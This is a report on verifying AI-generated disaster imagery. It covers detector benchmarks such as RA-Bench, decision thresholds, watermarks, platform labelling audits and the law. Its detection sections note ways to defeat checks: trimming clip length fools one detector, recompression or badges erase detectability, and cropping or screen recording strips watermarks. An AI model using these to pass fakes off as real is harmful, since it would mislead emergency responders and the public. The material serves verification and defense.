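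A reverse image search works best on recycled footage, because the search can find an older copy. A newly generated picture may have no older copy, so a search with no matches is not evidence that the picture is genuine. Staff should also open the matching pages and check their dates instead of relying on an AI summary of the results. After the knife attack on an English train in November 2025, the AI overview in Google Lens, a picture-search tool, misidentified a fake image of an injured man as a still from a BBC report. The overview linked to a BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The chatbot Grok told users that the same image appeared to be genuine.

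Checking the location would probably not have exposed the Daejeon picture as a fake. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*, police allege that its maker used ChatGPT to add a wolf to a photograph of a real Daejeon street. The buildings and road markings would therefore have looked right. The time is harder to fake, because the traffic, shadows and weather must also fit the moment when the wolf was supposedly there. Even a check of the time fails if the hoaxer starts from a photograph taken the same morning.

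Cameras and people on site are stronger checks because they do not depend on the picture. In Tagajo, a city in the same prefecture as Onagawa, people reported a bear-like animal along a river over several days in autumn 2025. According to Kumamap, police reviewed security camera footage and found a black cat. Nobody had used AI to deceive anyone, but police could identify the animal without knowing that. In Daejeon, police later traced the picture's maker partly by comparing the picture with CCTV footage from around the zoo. If searchers had checked that footage on the first morning, they would probably have seen no wolf at the intersection.

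Camera footage can show that a picture is false without showing that the place is safe. Lamington Viaduct, which carries a main railway line over the River Clyde in Scotland, failed structurally in December 2015 after the river washed away much of the foundation material under its piers. Divers had to go down to establish this, according to *Prosecution summary Network Rail Lamington Viaduct* (2021) by ORR, Britain's rail regulator. CCTV could have shown within minutes that the Carlisle Bridge did not look like the picture, but it could not have shown whether the earthquake had shifted a foundation. Network Rail therefore had some reason to inspect the bridge even after dismissing the picture, though perhaps not to keep every train waiting.

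The Lamington viaduct failure is also a reason to take doubtful reports of damage seriously. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Structural failure at Lamington viaduct* made recommendations to Network Rail about how it responds to reports of defects in structures over water and about its control centre procedures. The branch's chief inspector recalled an earlier accident at Glanrhyd in Wales, where four people died when a train fell from a collapsed bridge.

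Several reports can seem to corroborate each other when they all come from one picture. The Daejeon officials consulted zoo staff, who could judge only whether the animal resembled their wolf. Newspapers, the city and AFP then distributed the same image. That day, The Asia Business Daily's *"Please Be Careful"... Escaped Wolf from Daejeon O World Spotted* already described the wolf's move to the intersection as confirmed. In the leaflet *災害などが発生した時には…* (2026), Japan's Saitama Prefectural Police advise people to see how others and the media react to a claim after a disaster. This is sensible advice against many rumours, but in Daejeon it would have reinforced the error. A desk should count the people or instruments that observed the event, not the outlets that repeat the claim.

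More than 100 reported sightings of the wolf turned out to be false or based on doctored or AI-made images. One led to an hour-long search in a city about 23 kilometres away. The fire authorities then said they would send teams only after vets and experts had confirmed a report. That would save crews' time, but experts judging a picture face the same difficulty as the zoo staff did. The rule could also delay the response to a true report, and a tip about a sighting in a park finally led to the wolf's capture. Sending one officer to look while the main search stays where it is would use few resources and lose less time.

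The precaution should also be easy to end. Keeping Onagawa's nursery children indoors meant they missed some time outside, and a phone call could reverse it. Publishing the picture was harder to undo, because anyone could copy it before the town deleted it. The town could have announced an unconfirmed report of a bear near the nursery without the picture, and parents would have had the same reason to be careful.

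The word "unconfirmed" also belongs in the desk's own record. In Daejeon, the picture passed from the situation room to the fire department, the city and the press, and the uncertainty about it was lost along the way. An entry such as "one picture, photographer not reached, no camera check yet" makes the next office less likely to treat the sighting as fact. It also shows which checks still need to be done.

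### How well detectors and people spot fake crisis videos

Software would be the quickest check if it worked. Onagawa's two apps gave opposite answers, and a much larger test suggests this was more than bad luck. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RA-Bench from videos of disasters, wars, accidents and other public events. They cut 675 source videos into 5,774 clips and kept 1,830 after two rounds of human review and further pruning.

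The researchers gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description of what happened in it, to nine AI video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. Four of the generators were open-source and five were closed-source services run by companies. Some providers' safety filters rejected requests, so there are slightly fewer than nine fakes per real clip. They removed the sound and encoded all the videos the same way, so that a detector could not use a difference in file format as a clue.

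Someone could make a hoax by the same method, taking a genuine still from a disaster and generating video of what supposedly happened next. A reverse image search would then find the still, and the place would match. Staff could easily take both as signs that the video was real.

The researchers first tested seven traditional detectors, which are programs trained to score how likely an image or video is to be fake. They measured each detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots fakes caught against false alarms. This equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image or video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing has an AUC of 50%.

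In earlier published tests, these detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator that made the fakes. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, AUC was below 50%, so the detector tended to score real clips as more suspicious than fake ones. When Liang and colleagues set the detectors to flag no more than 5% of real clips, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes. Published rankings were also an unreliable guide for an agency choosing a detector, since the one ranked second of six in an earlier test came sixth on RA-Bench.

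General-purpose AI models that accept video did somewhat better. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes a model flags and the share of real clips it passes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 63.4% when asked only whether a clip was real or generated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed more than 99% of the real clips but caught fewer than 5% of the fakes, so its "real" verdicts were very weak evidence that a clip was real.

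Developers had fine-tuned two families of models, BusterX++ and Skyra, for this task by training them further on examples of real and generated video. BusterX++ labelled almost everything real and caught between 4.1% and 9.1% of each generator's fakes. The two versions of Skyra scored 68.5% and 69.5% in balanced accuracy, but much of this performance came from the time labels supplied with the frames. Skyra was far more likely to label clips fake if they ended at exactly five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy fell to about 54% or 55%. Trimming a clip by a fraction of a second might therefore get it past Skyra.

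People were better than most of the software, but not good enough to rely on. Twenty students trained by the researchers judged the clips without knowing their source. They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed-source ones, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest generator to detect. They also mistook real clips for generated ones 22.8% of the time. A duty officer with that error rate would dismiss more than one in five genuine videos of a disaster. Individual students recognised anywhere from 18.8% to 87.5% of the fakes, so how a report is judged could depend on who is on shift.

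Checking with software would help least with the fakes that people mistake for real. Liang and colleagues collected 633 fakes that five reviewers had all judged real. Gemini's balanced accuracy dropped to 54.7% on these fakes and their matching real clips. It flagged 34.3% of the fakes and correctly identified 75.2% of the real clips.

Videos also lose evidence as people share them. In a simulation with 150 real clips and 1,350 fakes, the researchers recompressed each video, halved its resolution, reduced it to eight frames a second and added a synthetic news badge. Across five set-ups, the share of fakes that the fine-tuned models detected fell from an average of 46.0% to 1.4%. Just adding the badge to a recompressed clip cut detection from 29.9% to 14.0%. A desk that receives a clip through several chat groups is likely to have a degraded copy, which is one reason to ask the sender for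 the original file.

RA-Bench contains only silent videos made from a real first frame, whereas all three pictures that prompted responders to act were stills. The reviewers saw no captions or comments, which might have helped or misled them. The results cover only particular models at one point in time, and newer detectors may do better, although they will have to deal with newer generators. Liang and colleagues suggest combining several detectors and forensic tools, and building watermarks into generated video. Analysis can expose a fake when there is time, but AFP confirmed that the Daejeon picture was inauthentic only after distributing it.

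### How much a check should change the decision

A detector's usefulness depends on how far its answer should change the desk's estimate. Suppose that 1,000 pictures of dangerous damage arrive and that 30% are fake. Suppose also that every fake shows damage that does not exist and every real picture shows damage that does. A detector is right 54.7% of the time on both kinds. It flags 164 of the 300 fakes and 317 of the 700 real pictures, so the chance that a flagged picture is fake is

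0.30 × 0.547 / (0.30 × 0.547 + 0.70 × 0.453) ≈ 34%.

The flag raised the estimated chance that the picture is fake from 30% to 34%. Suppose the desk makes an independent check that is right 95% of the time, such as a call to someone beside the bridge. The check contradicts 285 of the fakes and 35 of the real pictures, so a picture it contradicts has an 89% chance of being fake.

The 30% and the 95% are assumptions. The 54.7% is Gemini's score on the hardest fakes, but the calculation also assumes that Gemini is equally accurate on real and fake videos, when it actually missed most of those fakes and passed most of the real clips. The table repeats the calculation with Gemini's actual rates and with the students' results on closed-source fakes, counting "uncertain" as a pass. Gemini and the students judged different sets of videos, so the rows show how informative each answer is but can't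 be used to rank people against Gemini.

| Check | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right 54.7% of the time on both (assumed) | 54.7% | 45.3% | 34% | 26% |
| Gemini on the 633 hardest fakes | 34.3% | 24.8% | 37% | 27% |
| Student reviewers on closed-source fakes | 52.9% | 22.8% | 50% | 21% |
| Independent check right 95% of the time (assumed) | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

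Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, while the precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L > C, that is, when p > C/L.

If stopping the trains costs £100,000 and prevents a loss of £10 million, the threshold is 1%. Both amounts are invented. A derailment that killed people would cost far more, which would lower the threshold. With these figures, a controller who thinks a picture is 95% likely to be fake should still stop the trains. Network Rail's decision at Lancaster could therefore have been right even though the bridge was intact.

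The controller can use the same rule to decide when trains can run again. Suppose the controller starts with a 5% chance that the bridge is damaged. If the detector flags the picture, that chance falls only to about 4.2%, and the trains should stay where they are. If the independent check finds no damage, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and they can go. Starting from 70%, as in the earlier example, the same check result would leave an 11% chance of damage. The desk would need a second check, independent of the first, that also found no damage to bring the chance down to about 0.6%.

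The formula assumes that the precaution works completely and causes no harm of its own. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. The cost in the formula must also include the work that responders give up. Sending all the Daejeon search teams to the intersection gave up much more than it seemed to, because it took them away from the hills where the wolf was. A low threshold for warning residents therefore did not justify it. Even more was given up in Venezuela, where people ran from a rumoured tsunami while others lay trapped under rubble.

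One objection to such a low threshold is that anyone with an image generator could stop a railway. With the figures above, 100 stoppages cost £10 million, so the policy breaks even if one picture in 100 shows real damage. If hoaxes become common enough to push the share below that, controllers who follow the formula will keep the trains moving and ignore the rare picture that is real.

Faster checking reduces this problem. If the £100,000 is the cost of a 90-minute stoppage and the cost rises in proportion to time, a ten-minute stoppage costs about £11,000. The threshold then falls to roughly 0.1%, so the policy breaks even if one picture in 900 is real. Actual delays shrink by less than this, because trains that have missed their slots hold up others after the line reopens. Even so, a control room that can view a camera on the bridge, or ring someone who lives beside it, can reasonably take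 many more doubtful pictures seriously.

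## Labels, watermarks and platform measures

A control room can check a frightening video by phoning someone who lives near the scene, but most people who see the video on their phones cannot. AI companies and social media platforms have promised to help these viewers by labelling synthetic media. The company behind a generator marks everything the generator produces, and a platform that detects the mark shows viewers a label. The label is meant to tell them where the media came from without their having to study it. This works less often than the companies promised, because many marks are lost before the media reaches viewers and platforms miss many of those that remain.

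### How a mark gets from the generator to the viewer

Companies often put several marks on the same file. A visible watermark is a logo on the picture. A hidden watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but matching software can recognise. Content credentials are cryptographically signed data attached to a file. They record its origin and edits, including details such as the camera, editing software or AI system used. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, oversees the standard for them.

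When a generator attaches content credentials to a file, its software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code and the record of origin with a key that only the company holds. A program that reads the credentials computes the code again. If someone has changed the contents, the codes differ and the check fails. The signature protects the record from forgery, but anyone can still delete the credentials and leave an ordinary file.

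In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested what happens to a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Such a clip could lose its marks at several points.

1. Sora added a logo, a hidden watermark and credentials that included the words "Created using Generative AI". Some clips had fewer marks. Customers on a paid plan could download certain videos without the logo, and the version for software developers added neither the logo nor the credentials.
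2. Before posting, a user can crop out the logo or have an online service erase it. Recording the screen produces a new file without credentials.
3. At upload, the platform can read the credentials and add a label. All eight platforms in the test discarded the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed anything. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.
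4. If a viewer saves the clip and posts it elsewhere, the first platform's label stays behind, because it belongs to the web page and not to the file.
5. The next viewer can see a logo without help. Reading credentials takes a checking website or a badge such as LinkedIn's, which opens to show the software or camera involved and who issued the credentials, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. Reading a hidden watermark usually takes the detector of the company that added it.

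Hidden watermarks are the hardest to lose because the pattern is in the picture itself and remains when a platform discards the attached data. But Eurovision News Spotlight (2026), a verification network of European public broadcasters, warns that heavy compression, filters or editing can defeat the detector for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark. The network's journalists also saw the detector miss a Google-made image that someone had photographed on a screen. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector failed on some of the company's own images once they were cropped, which people often do before sharing pictures.

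The detectors have become easier to use since Hurricane Melissa. Anyone can now give an image or video to Google's chatbot Gemini and ask whether Google's tools made it. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, but its public checker accepts only still images and audio. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, surveyed 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven seemed to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. A duty officer with a picture of unknown origin might therefore have to try half a dozen websites and still not find out whether AI made it.

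### What happened to the marks during Hurricane Melissa

Many of the fake Hurricane Melissa videos that viewers took for real still had Sora's logo. Commenters on one clip asked whether anyone had helped a man carried away by floodwater, even though the clip also had an "AI" hashtag (Eurovision News Spotlight, *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*). Another marked clip, of a falling power pole, appeared on Facebook with the caption "praying for Jamaica" (Elmas, 2025, *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*).

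Sora was still new, and viewers who had never heard of it had no reason to read its logo as a warning. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a test in which the chatbot Grok also failed to identify 30% of Sora videos as fake, even though their logos were intact. Grok attributed one of them to "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist. A logo with the words "made by AI" might have worked better.

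The Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage* reported that someone had cropped or blurred the logo on other clips. A blurred patch where a logo should be is itself a clue, but few people scrolling through storm footage will look for one.

SynthID, a hidden watermark, worked better than the logos. One clip had almost half a million views and no AI label, but its watermark had survived the upload, and the Eurovision journalists used Google's detector to confirm where the clip came from. Only early testers could use the detector at the time, so viewers could not have made the same check.

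Even a perfect system for marking AI content would have missed the recycled footage, because cameras had recorded it. For part of the day Melissa struck Jamaica, TikTok's top result for the storm was a compilation with more than 1.3 million views, made mostly of clips from earlier storms. Elmas traced a similar compilation on Facebook to places including Mexico, Oman, Vietnam and Myanmar. Content credentials from the cameras could have shown the time and place of filming, but only if the cameras had added them and every platform since had kept them.

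### How often platforms label AI content

The Washington Post tested a single clip. Indicator ran a larger audit the same month, publishing 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

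The platforms had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Much of the failure came from companies writing and reading different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by the body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, explains the mismatch. OpenAI and Google recorded AI origin in different versions of the content credentials standard, while Meta used a separate metadata field. LinkedIn read both versions but not Meta's field, and Pinterest read OpenAI's version and Meta's field but not Google's version. Both platforms therefore recognised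 output from two of the three companies, which fits the score of 67%. Instagram seems to have read only Meta's field. A simple remedy is available, since each generator could write the mark in both places and each platform could check both.

These audits used files from cooperative companies, and their reports don't mention stripping the marks first, so ordinary posts should be labelled less often. In 2025, the research group AI Forensics examined TikTok and Instagram search results and found labels on about half of TikTok's AI imagery and 23% of Instagram's, though the Instagram figure is based on 13 posts. TikTok's rate was higher than in Indicator's audits, perhaps because many of the posts came from accounts that specialise in AI content and had disclosed it themselves.

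Platforms still rely heavily on such disclosure. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reported that platforms could often detect AI video but did not always tell viewers immediately. An unlabelled TikTok video with a fake voice-over of Donald Trump drew more than 3 million views within days. In a flood, a label added a day later is too late for most people deciding whether to leave.

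### Why a missing mark proves nothing

When a viewer's detector finds no mark in a picture, the picture may be real. It may also come from a generator that adds no marks, have lost its mark before reaching the viewer, or carry a mark that the detector cannot read.

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 pictures are fake. If half of the fakes still have a readable mark and no real picture has one, 150 of the 850 unmarked pictures are fake, or about 18%. If only one fake in ten has a readable mark, about 28% of the unmarked pictures are fake, almost the same as the 30% before anyone checked. These shares are invented, but the second case is closer to what a desk should expect from files that have passed through several chat groups.

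Marks are least useful against people who intend harm, whose fakes matter most to responders. Someone who wants to send rescuers to a false address can choose a generator that adds no mark, whereas a hobbyist who makes a shark video has no reason to remove the logo.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but only of provenance. Google adds its SynthID watermark to content that its tools have altered as well as content they have generated. If a resident used one of those tools to brighten a photograph of a flooded road, the image could set off the detector even though the flood was real.

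### What platforms can do in an emergency

A platform that finds a fake, or receives a report of one, can label it, show it to fewer people, attach a note from other users, stop paying the poster or remove it. It can also display official information more prominently. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from wars and from false claims that did not involve AI.

A fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, Israel, led to the best-documented ruling on labels, made by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. A user in the Philippines posted the video on June 15, 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, on a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source. It drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, according to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

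AFP's fact-checkers had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta copies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, which may be why this post did not receive one. Labels on video otherwise depended on the poster's disclosure or on someone referring the video to a specialist team. Neither is likely to work when the people running a page are trying to deceive others during a war.

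The Board ruled in 2026 that Meta should have given the post its "High Risk AI" label, which is for content that could deceive people on important matters. Some members also wanted Meta to demote such content or stop recommending it. By the time of the ruling the post was gone, because Meta had removed the page for inauthentic behaviour after the Board asked about the accounts behind it. The Board had taken up the case only in November, five months after the war. Its rulings on single posts bind Meta, but WITNESS, a human rights organisation, points out that Meta can reject its policy recommendations.

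It is uncertain how much an earlier label would have helped. The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who research AI labels, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But a person who knows that a video is fake may still share it, and patchy labelling could lead viewers to trust unlabelled content.

Reducing a post's reach would limit the harm without requiring platforms to rule on every copy. *Extreme Weather* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, suggests that platforms' ranking systems have often done the opposite. The group examined 300 of the most-liked misleading posts about extreme weather from prominent climate-change deniers, 100 each from X, YouTube and Meta's platforms. On X, 88 of the 100 posts came from verified accounts, a paid status that gives posts priority in ranking.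 On YouTube, 30 of the 100 videos appeared with at least one other misleading video among the top five recommendations.

X corrects posts mainly through community notes, which appear only if enough contributors with different points of view approve them. One copy of the Melissa shark video had a note saying that AI had created it, according to KSL's *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media sites*. A fake picture of a damaged Jamaican hospital eventually received a note too, according to the Miami Herald. By the time the Miami Herald published its report, people had shared or liked the picture tens of thousands of times, and the New Zealand Herald had used it in a news story.

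The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a note on only one of the 100 posts from X. Over 90% of the notes that users write never appear, according to a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas that AFP cited in Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*. The requirement that users with different views agree on a note is probably the greatest obstacle for political claims, such as the false claim that FEMA was confiscating food, and these made up much of the centre's sample. People with different politics can agree that a shark in a swimming pool is fake, so notes may work better on synthetic disaster footage than the 1% figure implies, but they would still have to appear within hours.

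On March 3, 2026, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI. A second violation would mean permanent exclusion from the programme, but the posts could stay up. The policy targets the motive that Henry Ajder saw behind the Melissa videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* described it as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) reported that X would find violations through community notes, metadata and other signals from AI tools.

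A week later the rule had made little visible difference. Joe Bodnar, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. The account that posted the fake video of the Burj Khalifa on fire ignored a request from X's head of product to label it, and the video passed two million views. A week is too short to judge a 90-day penalty, but the design has clear gaps. The rule depends on notes that rarely appear and metadata that anyone can remove, and many people who post fakes are not in the programme. It also covers only armed conflict, so it would not have applied to the Melissa videos.

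Rules about payment need enforcement as well. YouTube already barred harmful misinformation from earning advertising revenue, yet the Center for Countering Digital Hate found advertisements beside 29 of the 100 misleading YouTube videos it examined.

Of these measures, only removal stops people seeing a post altogether. TikTok took down more than two dozen Melissa fakes after AFP reported them, so its speed depended on journalists. The compilation of old storms was gone within a day, though it is unclear whether TikTok or the uploader deleted it. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta removes misinformation that is "likely to directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm", and the Board agreed that the Haifa video did not meet this standard. A fabricated tsunami alert probably would, since people may abandon a rescue to flee. The clips of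 Jamaicans jet-skiing before the storm are harder to judge because they contained no instructions.

Platforms can promote official sources without having to judge each post. During the Los Angeles fires, 44 misleading posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones drew about 408 million views on X, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Relevant posts from ten large news outlets drew about 148 million, and those from ten emergency organisations drew about 33 million.

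That ratio overstates the danger to people near the fires. Jones has a national audience, and most of the views presumably came from far outside Los Angeles. The posts alleged a globalist plot and the seizure of food, and residents could get evacuation orders by phone alert without opening X. The study did not select any of the posts for their use of AI. The comparison does show that official information does not reach the top of a feed on its merits alone. YouTube put information panels on 59 of the 100 misleading videos, but the panels were too general to help. They linked to pages such as the United Nations' "What Is Climate Change?", when someone near a fire would need a map of the evacuation zones.

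### The law on labels and platforms

Legal duties have begun to replace the companies' promises. The European dates below come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

| Rule | Who must act | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
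| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generators | Mark output in a form that software can read | August 2, 2026, for new systems; December 2, 2026, for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use generators to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest | Disclose the use of AI | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with at least 1 million users | Offer a public detector for their own output | August 2, 2026 |
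| China's labelling measures | Generators and platforms | Apply visible labels and hidden ones in metadata | September 1, 2025 |

Indicator also lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that had approved labelling rules or were about to apply them in March 2026.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the European duties. It recommends several layers of marking because no single technique is good enough. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that companies that sign the section for providers agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detector. Indicator counted 82 signatories to that section. Breaching Article 50 itself can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

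The European rules have a gap at upload, where The Washington Post found that every platform discarded the credentials. Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Commission's draft guidelines generally did not treat platforms that only host other people's content as "deployers", who must disclose deepfakes. The code encourages platforms to preserve marks but cannot oblige them to. A California law signed in October 2025, by contrast, will require large platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information indicating that AI generated or altered a piece of content.

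In Europe, platforms' duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. Articles 34, 35 and 37 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to be audited. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act made these assessments and audits the starting point for judging an AI system built into such a platform.

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, its crisis provision, applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can then require very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to limit that contribution. This procedure would suit a pandemic or a war, but a flash flood in one valley would be over before the board met and might not count as a crisis under the definition.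 Article 48, on voluntary crisis protocols, is more useful for local emergencies because platforms can agree in advance to display information from the authorities prominently.

### Police penalties, platform policy and free expression

Chinese police also punish people who post false reports. Qianlong's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026), an article on a Beijing news site, describes several cases from July 2026. In Nanjing, a person surnamed Di photographed an electronics shop, used AI to add typhoon damage to the picture, and posted it with a claim that the storm had torn the shop apart overnight. Police gave Di an administrative penalty. Others received penalties for posting that eight people had died in a tornado in Ezhou and for presenting an old flood video from elsewhere as new flooding in Ningbo.

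Only the first of these cases involved AI. The police act against falsehood, whatever technology is used, so they can also pursue the rumours and recycled footage that watermarks miss. It is less clear whether the penalties deter anyone. The BBC reported that fake disaster videos spread quickly in China that same summer. There might have been more without the penalties. The police also cannot easily act against people abroad, such as the person in the Philippines who posted the Haifa video.

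Outside states such as California, people in the United States depend largely on each platform's own policies, which can change quickly. In January 2025, the month of the Los Angeles fires, Meta announced that it would end its American expert fact-checking programme. X no longer has a policy against harmful false claims, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its head of product announced the payment rule in a post.

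The main objection to stricter control is that it would suppress legitimate speech and true reports. The Oversight Board holds that misleading AI content is "not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict freedom of expression". Satire is an obvious case, and the EU code allows lighter disclosure for it and for art. The Ezhou case raises a more serious worry. Qianlong's article calls the death toll false partly because no official source had confirmed it, but most accurate reports also lack official confirmation in the first hours of a disaster. In Kerr County, more than half an hour passed between a firefighter's request for an alert and the county's message. A resident who posted accurately about the flood in that time would have had no official confirmation, and fear of a penalty might have kept them from posting.

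Supporters of platform measures can reply that most of these measures do not stop anyone from speaking. A label or note leaves the post up, and a creator who loses advertising revenue can still post. Platforms can limit removal to false content likely to cause physical harm within hours, too soon for viewers to hear the other side. This is a good answer to the objection about satire, and a reason to prefer the Board's approach to the Ezhou penalty.

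An AI label can be wrong and discredit a true report. If a platform puts "AI" on a resident's real video of rising water, neighbours may ignore it, and an appeal that takes months will not help them. A platform should therefore base an AI label on a mark it has found or on the poster's own disclosure, not on a detector's estimate based on how the video looks. It should also distinguish content that AI generated from content that AI only edited, as Meta's "AI Info" panel already can. For an unmarked video that may be false, a notice that nobody has confirmed the location, with a link to the local emergency agency, would be accurate whether or not AI made the video.

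## Correcting false content and proving that a message is official

A platform can put a link to the local emergency agency under a doubtful video, but the link helps only if the agency has posted an answer. Agency staff have to notice the rumour, decide whether to answer it, write the answer and get it to the public. People also have to believe that the answer comes from the agency, now that anyone can forge a governor's notice or a police press conference.

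### Choosing which falsehoods to answer

*Tactical Responses to False and Misleading Information*, a guide on the website of Virginia's emergency management department, dates from the aftermath of Hurricanes Helene and Milton. It advises emergency managers to monitor social media, if possible with help from their local fusion center (an office where agencies pool information about threats), and then to act quickly on false claims that could spread and harm the response.

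They could not answer every false claim. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) extracted 914 false claims from 521 Reddit posts about the two hurricanes. If each claim took 15 minutes to check and answer, one person would need about 228 hours, nearly six working weeks. Many of the claims presumably repeat each other, which would reduce the work, but this count covers only one platform.

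Yao and colleagues propose a two-stage method for setting priorities. First, an AI model, GPT-5.1, lists the separate claims in each post's text, images, video frames and links. It searches the web for evidence about each claim, then checks its own verdicts and keeps only the claims it still classifies as false. Listing claims separately matters because a post can mix true statements with false ones.

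In the second stage, people rate each false claim on two scales, each with only a high and a low value:

- Believability is high if the claim resembles what ordinarily happens in disasters, and low if it depends on a fantastic conspiracy or an impossible technology.
- Harmfulness is high if people who believed the claim might act in a way that endangers them or hampers the response. The raters assume belief here, so that they don't count it twice.

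Claims that rate high on both believability and harm come first, such as the claim that the $750 FEMA offered to hurricane survivors was a loan. It is believable because governments do lend money after disasters, and harmful because a family that fears debt may not apply and may then go without food or medicine. A false report that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World was just as believable, but few people would have acted differently because of it. The story that the storm had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park could have caused unrest, but most people would not have believed it.

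Three trained annotators rated 300 claims from the hurricanes and 300 from the Los Angeles fires. All three agreed on 76% to 84% of claims, depending on the scale and the disaster. Yao and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce the majority's ratings. Older language models, trained on part of the ratings, put at most half of the claims in the correct category out of four. GPT-5.1 did best when its instructions included examples of human ratings. It matched the majority on believability for 91% of claims, on harmfulness for 72% and on both for 67%. It could help sort a queue, but a person should look at the claims it ranks low, since about a third of its categories were wrong.

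The first stage would probably do worse during a disaster than it did in the study. The annotators agreed with the model on 98% or 99% of the claims it had extracted. But every claim came from a post that earlier researchers had labelled false, and the study used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about ten months after the Los Angeles fires, when fact-checks were easy to find. The model's instructions also let it call a claim false if the available evidence left the claim "substantially unsupported". Many true reports would fit that description in the first hour of a flood, so an agency using this method needs a third verdict, "not known yet".

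The annotators judged what survivors would find believable without asking any survivors. The rating scales also leave out how many people have seen a claim and how few believers it takes to do damage. During Oregon's wildfires, a handful of armed men were enough to set up a roadblock. Because the scales count a loss of confidence in emergency agencies as high harm, an agency that rated claims about itself could end up rebutting its critics first, so a partner outside the agency would be a better judge of those claims.

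### Answering at once or leaving a rumour alone

In November 2026, people on social media told Americans to prepare for 90 days off the grid, citing a nationwide halt to flights, a Microsoft outage and an upcoming test of the national alert system as signs of a catastrophe. FEMA, which had announced the test in September, replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here", according to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026). Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told the reporter that the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine", and that a viral post does not show that many people believe it.

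FEMA was probably still right to answer. The test was going to interrupt television and radio across the country, so people would have wondered about it anyway.

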